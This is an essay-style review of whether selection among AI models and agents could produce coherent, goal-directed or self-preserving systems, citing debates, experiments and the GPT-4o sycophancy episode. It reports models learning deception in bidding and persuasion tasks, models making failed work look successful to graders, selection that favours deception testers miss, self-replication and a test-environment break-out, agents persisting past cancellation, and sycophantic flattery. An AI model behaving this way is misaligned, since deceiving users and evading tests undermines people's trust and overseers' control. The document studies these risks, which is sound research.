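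Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but too vague for regulators. For them, the central question is whether a system can become a lineage, and they propose checking it for five properties: it can create new instances of itself, what it learns persists in a form that others can inherit, it has a way to generate variants, something selects among the variants, and it has access to tools such as a browser or cloud computing.

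An ordinary coding assistant has some of these properties. Its maker produces variants, customers choose among them, and it can run commands. But it doesn't launch copies of itself, and it may forget most of a session when the session ends. Saved notes would let it keep information between sessions. If later copies of Birch read the note recording its choice of date library, the note acts as a limited form of heredity. The same file could also pass on a goal.

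### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry answered Müller and colleagues in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and later condensed the argument into a letter that PNAS published in July. The letter's main charge was that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended their view in the same journal, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*

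Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which variants spread. They think this resembles ecology more than selective breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and breeds, and that this variety of tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type. His reasoning seems sound for traits on which buyers disagree. But almost every buyer wants a job finished without waste, so coherence on ordinary tasks could spread even if buyers' other preferences differ.

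Another dispute is whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that people bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had no effect on who was in control, but select AI for the abilities that let humans control other species. In their reply, they add that a more useful system may be harder to control. Boudry points out that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. Chess engines show that selection for skill at a task need not produce wider ambitions. But a chess game has fixed rules and an end, and an engine's moves don't affect whether it keeps running, whereas an agent managing a company's servers can affect whether it keeps running.

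The reply stresses that tests of complex AI will have to be "phenotypic", meaning that testers examine what a system does without understanding how it works. Such tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but says breeders have always selected this way. The breeders' record is more reassuring about common traits than about rare ones, because frequent reversals like Birch's would show up within a few dozen tests, while a goal that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances might never appear.

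Müller and colleagues hold that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the way their training text suggests. He argues that a real deceiver, in the biological sense, gains something from the false signal, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so the trait is a disadvantage.

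That defence doesn't account for how models are graded. During training and testing, a model that makes failed work look successful can earn a higher score, and the developer then strengthens or keeps whatever produced that score. The model's future then depends on the deception, even if the model wants nothing. Retraining also has a limit, because punishing only the deception that testers detect could favour the kind they miss. Müller and colleagues describe a similar effect in another context. They compare imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria, and Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate escaped AIs would have this effect.

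The dispute over timing is mainly about self-replication. The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible. Boudry also wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents and expects some to escape eventually. He predicts a long arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* objects that the escape has in effect begun, citing an incident in which an agent system using OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By Rana and Singh's criteria, such a break-out demonstrates access and perhaps copying, but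 a lineage would also need variants that persist and compete.

The remaining exchanges concern policy more than evolution. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry answers that precaution has also caused deaths, for example by delaying vaccines, and that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for an immensely long time. Müller and colleagues reply that their comparison was about regulation, since people had known how new diseases might reach humans and could have done more to prevent it. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they call for absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would keep human breeders in charge of selection but would not determine which traits they select for.

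### Danger without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their position in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) cite it among several warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. They also make the compatible point that selection can produce agents that look selfish when no agent is pursuing its own interest. If so, harmful behaviour is poor evidence that a system has lasting goals, and a system without such goals may still be unsafe.

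Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that AI development selects for survival. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he writes that developers adjust weights to reduce errors on tasks, choose architectures that learn efficiently, and keep the datasets and training procedures that yield useful models. None of these practices rewards a system for keeping itself in existence. An animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, so its abilities have to serve survival, whereas developers can still learn from a failed training run.

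Drexler expects the usual result to be "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Such a system can reason about goals and pursue one it is given, but goals don't organise everything it does. Many products also combine several models, each of which runs briefly and then stops. Customers pay for the whole product to be coherent. If one model plans a website, another writes the code and a third checks it, their work can fit together even if none of them has stable preferences.

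Drexler sees a danger that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people. Social media companies optimised their systems for engagement, and the systems caused addiction and polarisation by doing what the companies had selected them to do.

His argument shows that developers seldom select for persistence directly, but persistence could still become more common if it correlates with traits they do select for. Suppose an agent works on a project for 21 days, and each day there is a 2% chance that a restart wipes out its work. An agent that takes no precautions has about a 65% chance of finishing (0.98²¹). One that saves its progress and arranges to resume after a restart finishes nearly every time. A developer who kept the agents that completed the most projects would strongly favour the second, without rewarding self-preservation directly.

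Drexler allows for such exceptions, accepting that reinforcement learning, architectures that maintain a goal over time, the pursuit of profit and the imitation of human text can all lead to goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He regards these as results of particular design choices, which developers can change. Imitation may be the most important for the comparison with breeding. Dogs had drives before anyone bred them, because they descend from wolves. Language models learn from the writing of people who have ambitions and fear death, so developers also start with systems that already have some tendencies.

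### What a breeder of useful agents would select for

Suppose Birch's maker keeps whichever candidates finish the most assigned work for the least money. The maker would then be selecting for coherence within a task, at least when the task is long enough that reversing course wastes steps. Hendrycks's companies, Boudry and Friederich's domesticators, and Drexler's developers would all have reason to prefer an agent that sticks to a sensible plan.

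The same breeder would not want an assistant to apply one ranking of outcomes to every task. One customer may ask for the fastest possible web page, even if it is less accessible, and the next may ask for the reverse. A useful assistant should keep to the first ranking throughout the first task and drop it for the second. A researcher who pooled its choices from both tasks and ignored the instructions would call it inconsistent. Heylighen (2026) holds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the goals of language models come from users' prompts, whereas an organism's come from its need to maintain itself. This readiness to take on other people's goals is much of what makes an assistant worth buying.

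Strong goals of its own would usually make a model less useful. An assistant that cared about accessibility above all else would serve a customer with other priorities badly. An agent that protects a 21-day project is useful until day 21, but if it keeps itself running afterwards, someone has to pay for the computing. Developers, like breeders, would therefore tend to remove lasting goals that visibly harm the work or raise costs. They would not remove a goal in this way if it leads a model to do excellent work for now.

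Different selectors would push in different directions.

| Selector | Coherence within tasks | Lasting goals of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who tests cost and success on long tasks | Favoured | Disfavoured if they affect results |
| Users who rate single answers | Little pressure, and agreeable contradictions may win | Little pressure |
| Company that wants an agent to run a business for a year | Strongly favoured | Assigned goals must last, and may be hard to tell from the model's own |
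| Open environment with self-copying agents | Favoured where waste slows copying | Favoured in complex agents if they help copies spread |

The year-long assignment is the hardest case. Its owner wants an agent that remembers its aims, resists distraction and recovers from interruptions, but these traits would also help an agent pursue aims of its own. An agent serving the owner's aims would behave differently from one pursuing its own if the owner changed the plan or replaced the agent halfway through. Like a breeder, a developer could test for this by interrupting candidates during long projects and keeping those that handed over their work. Selecting only for finished projects would not reward a willing handover, and might select against it.

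## Experiments that put AI agents under selection

Since 2023, researchers have tested some of these ideas by letting only some language-model agents leave successors. The agents in an experiment usually share one underlying model and differ only in their written instructions, so a new generation needs no training.

Other experiments that people cite as evidence of AI evolution involve a single model rather than a population. The model trains on its own successes or rewrites its own instructions. This is learning within one agent, and it can change behaviour even if no agent replaces another.

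| Experiment | What carries over | What decides | Kind of change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | System prompt | Profit and bankruptcy | Selection between agents | Random removal and copying |
| Donor Game | Written strategies | Final resources | Selection between agents, plus redesign | Earlier generations |
| Training for an audience | Weights | A simulated audience's choices | Learning within one model | The untrained model |
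| Bidding for contracts | Rewritten instructions | The agent's own reflection | Learning within one agent | The agent before rewriting |
| Simulated alignment tests | Abstract "beliefs" | Test scores | Selection between simulated models | Other tests and strengths of selection |

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these experiments. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. Every prompt descended from the same two-sentence prompt, which described an arithmetic-answering service and explained how to submit an answer. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

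An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token it wrote (a token is a short fragment of text, and AI companies commonly bill by the token). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

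Under these rules, a typical early agent soon went bankrupt. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it lost an average of 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units a round in the first market, so its money lasted about five rounds. It needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the second market, it had to answer in 100 tokens, but the average answer at the start was 309 tokens long.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
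|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral, no payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The fall to 10% is the most striking result, because neither the payments nor the charges in that market depended on accuracy. Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was about as strong within each condition. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy too, as the theory of correlated response predicts. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator", while the market with fines produced "Double-check your calculations".

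The agents could not have planned any of this. Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the payment rule either, and its instructions were the same in every condition. An agent that answered without showing its work was following a prompt that had survived because it was cheap to run.

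In the neutral condition, two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and each replacement got its prompt from a randomly chosen member of the population. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but success did not affect which ones spread. Average turnover in the two markets was 0.74 and 1.99 agents per round, so removing two agents per round gave the neutral prompts at least as many chances to change as the market prompts had.

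Accuracy in the neutral condition nevertheless rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter. A model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to add detail, and the extra instructions may lead to more careful work. In the Price equation, such a bias is part of the change between parents and offspring, not selection.

Populations in the market with fines gained 57 points, but the neutral control populations gained 29 points without selection. The final gap of 27 points between the two is therefore a better estimate of what selection added. In the market with token charges, selection worked against this upward drift, and the selected populations ended 57 points below the neutral ones. Selection there was also harsh enough that in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder.

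Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and they tuned the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Neither market priced both accuracy and tokens, although many real customers do. Each problem also stood alone, so the agents had no earlier decisions to contradict. On a longer job, a charge per token would penalise Birch's reversals, but also rereading notes and checking a new step against an earlier decision. Selection for lower token use could therefore make an agent more or less consistent, depending on whether it removed the reversals or the checks first.

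### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give some of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent can do better in the short run by keeping its units while others give. The donor sees how generous the recipient was in its last turn as a donor, how generous the recipient's partner in that turn had been before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

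Vallinder and Hughes tested groups of AI agents that could give resources to one another. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models, all since superseded. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and groups of GPT-4o agents became less so, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. The first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed, so small initial differences may have determined the outcome.

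Selection probably contributed. In Claude's best run, it favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This could be the same kind of bias that raised accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition and acknowledge that they cannot rule this bias out.

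The experimenters also told the agents in the prompt to maximise their final resources, and that the best-performing half would survive. A new agent could reason its way to a better strategy, so part of the change came from redesign rather than selection. Any apparent pursuit of resources was also behaviour the experimenters had requested.

The strategies became more elaborate, but not necessarily more coherent. One Claude agent in the tenth generation based its donations on a weighted average of three earlier ones, adjusted them at random by up to 2 percentage points, and planned to give more in the final 14% of rounds. It could never apply that last rule because it didn't know how many rounds there would be. The rule therefore didn't affect the agent's results, so there was no selection pressure to remove it. The random adjustment made the agent's choices slightly less consistent by design.

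The same models under the same payoffs can also produce different winners depending on which players selection compares. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines selection among deployed models in a game where a group must reach a shared target to avoid the risk of a loss. When selection compares only players at one table, it favours Qwen3-235B, which contributes least, and groups reach the target less often than with a model picked at random. In larger populations, selection favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk is moderate or high. These results do not hold when selection is weak.

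### Learning within one agent

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The competing messages all came from one model, whose weights changed during training, so the procedure resembles the reinforcement learning that developers use more than customers choosing between products.

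Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though usually from a low level. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose the most, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The exception was false claims in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama models trained by different methods, and the 14% rise was from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches.

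More misrepresentation also didn't always bring many more wins. One version of Qwen misrepresented products more often after training (1.4% of pitches, up from 0.9%) but hardly won more sales. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from training a model on its own output. When they described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biography, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. The models did become more persuasive. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time.

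*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based on the bidders' public statements. An auditor, also GPT-4o, knew each bidder's true abilities and counted its false claims. After a session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The study tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

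When the instructions did not mention deception, rewriting raised win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns that contained deception rose for all six models, including from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. But deception was already common before any rewriting, when agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. Afterwards, they did so in 90–98%.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population reproduced. Agents steered towards honesty could also win. Gemini won every contract under that steering, while using deception in about 40% of its turns. Agents on the "neutral" path reflected without a push towards honesty or deception, but they still learned from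 the results.

Ying and colleagues did look for intentions in what the agents wrote while reflecting. On the neutral path, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns. This suggests planning, but towards a goal the researchers had assigned. They did not test whether the agent would pursue any goal after the bidding ended.

### Alignment tests as selection pressure

The simulation by Eicher contains no language models. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers attached. One is how well the belief scores on an alignment test, and the other is how much good or harm it does in the world. A model's chance of being the parent of any given successor is proportional to

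exp(β × test score),

where β is the strength of selection. With β = 5, a model that scores 0.2 higher than another leaves about 2.7 times as many successors on average.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well on the test but does harm. If the scores and the real effects have a correlation of ρ, the expected starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The initial share of deceptive beliefs, which score well on the test but are harmful, is 25% when the test carries no information about real effects (ρ = 0) and about 10% at ρ = 0.8. It is zero with a perfect test (ρ = 1), because no harmful belief scores well. At ρ = 0, the share rose to an average of 35% after selection, across 50 runs, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly and harmful beliefs were as likely as helpful ones to score well.

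In a version with three clusters of beliefs, 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Part of that increase arises because the 32% includes every harmful belief that tests well, including some from the neutral cluster, while the 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster.

Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value. Improving the evaluators' judgement reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both with random mutation reduced the share by 9 points, raised real value and left test scores about the same.

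The results depend on assumptions about how beliefs relate to scores, which Eicher did not fit to data from real models. Each belief also contributes to a model's score separately, so holding two contradictory beliefs doesn't in itself lower its score. The simulation can represent selection for passing tests, but not a penalty for inconsistency.

### Whether anyone has measured coherence

None of these five studies measured coherence or goal-directedness as an outcome, and it seems no other experiment that puts AI agents under selection has done so.

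The most closely related experiments do not measure whether agents become coherent or goal-directed. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023) measures cooperation among agents that inherit a one-sentence description of their personality. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* also measures cooperation, and its population keeps fluctuating around a favoured combination of model and instructions rather than settling on one. *TerraLingua* (2026) measures novelty and social structure among agents that have limited lifespans and pass on slightly altered personality scores.

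Two other systems come closer to how developers build models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) adds a new coding agent to its archive only if the agent can still edit code, so it selects directly for the ability to produce successors. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trains each generation on tasks that earlier generations solved, discarding failed attempts, and finds that planning improves substantially. Better planning might well reduce reversals like Birch's, but an agent can plan well and still have gaps or cycles in its preferences.

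*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports coherence as an outcome, but its experiment involved no selection between agents. Brown and Young trained 108 small neural networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. Afterwards, each network faced all 276 pairings of 24 objects, 100 times each. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs and used the scores to predict which object the network would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

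The training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. Networks also kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on a second. So training for one goal can leave an agent with an approximate ranking of things it was never trained to choose between. But a simple visual bias, such as an attraction to crosses, could produce much of that ranking. Brown and Young measured the networks only after training, so their result doesn't show how much training increased the networks' consistency.

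Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *Alignment by Socialization* that training and selection may push consistency in opposite directions. Their model applies the logic of the nesting animals to copies of an AI agent. The environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, so the fastest-growing lineage mixes the two choices in the same 80–20 ratio.

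Brennan and colleagues trained small networks to repeat their own rewarded actions, and these networks moved towards always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often. Networks trained on their whole history to predict which action would be rewarded came close to the mixture of actions. In this setting, ordinary reward training made choices more uniform than selection between copies would have. The networks did not compete to reproduce. Brennan and colleagues also propose an experiment on a language model, but it would measure how often the model breaks rules.

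### The missing experiment

An experiment on coherence could reuse most of Pilgrim and colleagues' market. Agents would start with different prompts and do jobs of about twenty steps, such as building a small website. Each agent would receive a fixed fee for each job that passed its tests and pay for every token it used. The experimenters would withhold the payment rule from the agents and from the model that rewrote their prompts.

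Every agent would take the same preference test before the first round and after the last, and the results would never affect its pay. Twelve options unrelated to the jobs would be enough, making 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. If an agent chose at random, about 55 of those groups would form cycles. Asking about each pair five times in each order would take 660 questions and would let the experimenters distinguish firm cycles from near-ties and from a habit of picking the first option. They would separately count reversals during the jobs.

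The experimenters would need to test goal-directedness separately, for example by interrupting or cancelling a job and seeing what the agent did next. If the agent returned to an interrupted job, that would show it was pursuing the assigned goal, at least if the score was adjusted for skill. Continuing to work on a cancelled job would be a warning sign, though the agent might only have misread the cancellation message.

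In each round, the neutral control should remove as many agents as went bankrupt in the matching market run, but choose them at random and take the new prompts from random parents. A third condition would select for success on short jobs without charging for tokens. If consistency rose as much in that condition as in the market, the rise in the market would probably be a by-product of skill rather than a response to the cost of reversals.

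| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reversals and cycles fall equally in all conditions | The rewriting of prompts favours consistency |
| Both fall equally under the two kinds of selection, but not in the neutral control | Consistency comes with greater skill |
| Only reversals fall, and only in the market with token charges | Selection improves working habits but not preferences |
| Both fall, and only in the market with token charges | Selection against waste makes preferences more consistent |

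Agents within a run are related, so the sample size is the number of runs. If the difference between two conditions were as large as the typical spread between runs, about 17 runs of each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference half that size would take about 64 runs of each.

Prompts might influence a model's preferences too little for selection to have an effect. The first preference test would show whether the agents' preferences differed, and comparing parents with offspring would show whether the differences were inherited. If they were not, the experimenters could pass traits on through the weights instead. In some lines, they would train each successor on its predecessor's cheapest successful jobs, and in others on the same number of successful jobs picked at random. This would be slower and more expensive, but much closer to how one generation of models shapes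 the next.

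## What product competition has rewarded

Companies run a loose version of this experiment whenever they choose which candidate model to release, but they have no control group and keep most of the results private. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and which became the default for most users.

### The GPT-4o case

Over the next year OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for each update the company trained the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning that scored its answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

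*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave them to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. A version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter, but OpenAI released it on April 25.

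Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal. The chatbot praised the plan's potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

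So users' approval changed each candidate's weights during training, but it affected selection between models only in the A/B tests, where it helped decide which candidate survived.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, also flattered users. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding, so flattery survived as a correlated trait.

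On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. Many users were upset, including one quoted by Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* who relied on the old model for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Ticong (2025), in *‘We Hear You’: OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that customers were cancelling their subscriptions. The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

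GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users, who had to pick it from a menu. Users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Less than a month after that, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, according to its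 *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Whether flattery is a form of coherence

Suppose two programmers ask Birch which of two database designs is better. Each mentions liking a different one, and Birch recommends to each the design they already like. Birch has no stable ranking of the designs, because its answer depends on who is asking.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy as a failure of consistency. It tests models on multiple-choice questions in which the user has stated a preference for a wrong answer. A consistent model would give the same answer as it does without that hint. By this standard, competition for users' approval made GPT-4o less coherent in April 2025.

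One could instead describe the flattering model as perfectly consistent, with users' approval as the outcome it ranks highest. This is Rohin Shah's objection again, though it is less contrived here than for the fruit-swapping agent, because training did reward approval. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour. A model that pursues approval should turn harsh when a user plainly enjoys harsh criticism, while a model with a habit of praising will keep praising. The answer about the cereal cafe looks more like habit, since the user was joking, but the model may have missed the joke.

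Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would not necessarily have favoured consistency. HH also won on how often people came back, and some of the users who protested in August had used GPT-4o for a year. They missed its warmth and familiar character. They also had some reason to complain about consistency, because GPT-5 chose automatically between several underlying models, which Willison thought made its answers much less predictable for experienced users. But that complaint is about the product as a whole, and a company could address it without giving any of the models more stable preferences.

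### What buyers of agents choose

Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* suggests that consumers' purchases push AI towards usefulness and sycophancy, and that armies would push it towards obedience. Someone who pays for an agent to finish a job has less reason to reward flattery, and companies that buy agents seem to care most about reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production*, which surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies, found that reliability was the top development challenge, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).

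However, buyers can get reliability without a consistent model. In 16 of the 20 case studies, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent always checked insurance coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. Such an agent can't reverse the plan, because its developers fixed it. In the paper's survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. Short runs contain few decisions that could conflict, so buyers see little of a model's inconsistency.

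That survey dates from 2025, and agents have become far more important since. By 2026, coding and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, so it is one of the better places to see what buyers choose.

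The evidence on price has changed quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, estimated that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. It compared models of different quality, so buyers may have been more sensitive to price than this suggests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data showing that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80% of tokens from May to September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing.

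Cheaper tokens don't necessarily strengthen selection against waste. At those 2025 prices, an open model could use eight times as many tokens as a closed one on the same job without costing more. A customer who switched from Alder to a cheap model that behaves like Birch might therefore see more reversals but pay less.

What buyers want could affect consistency in either direction.

| Buyers want | How this could favour consistency | How it could fail to |
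|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The same job should turn out well every time | A fixed workflow can make up for an erratic model |
| Low cost | Reversals use tokens | So do rereading notes and checking earlier decisions |
| Instruction-following | The agent keeps to one customer's priorities throughout a job | The next customer may want the opposite |
| Autonomy | More decisions have to fit together with nobody checking | The agent may persist with a bad plan |

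Buyers act on their preferences quickly. In daily data from January to April 2025, *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of an improved model rose and settled within a few weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that older versions lose share within each application, so their decline isn't only due to some applications shrinking while others grow. Large companies that have tested a model thoroughly in their own systems probably switch more slowly. But these usage data don't show why a developer switched, because a new version may be more consistent, more skilled and cheaper at once.

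### What one generation passes to the next

Success in the market affects later models only if something carries over from one model to the next. The most direct route is through the weights, because a company updating an existing model can reuse its pretrained network and everything that network learned in pretraining. A model that starts from a fresh pretraining run inherits no weights.

Models can also inherit traits through training data. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI mentions training on answers written by existing models, and a developer can go further with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". But Irpan and colleagues found that training a model on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave worse results in nearly every comparison than training it on its own fresh answers. Developers therefore have a reason not to reuse old models'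 answers when training new ones.

Developers also carry methods over from one model to the next, including tests prompted by earlier mistakes. After the rollback, OpenAI started adding checks for sycophancy to its release process, and these could affect every later model even if OpenAI reused no weights or answers from the earlier one.

Finally, companies write down the character they want. Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude the final authority on how the model should behave. Claude uses the document to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train future versions on the results. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Earlier models therefore have some influence on both the constitution and the training data based on it. A written description of character can make successive models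 resemble each other even when they share no weights, but it passes on only what the writers thought to include.

A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues found an unplanned route for traits to pass from one model to another, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything besides numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest. Although the student never sees a word about cats, it sometimes names them as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

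In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the preference transfers because teacher and student start with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, each step that makes the student better at imitating the teacher's numbers then also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, so the student acquires the preference too. They found no such transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found none between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher and 1.2% afterward.

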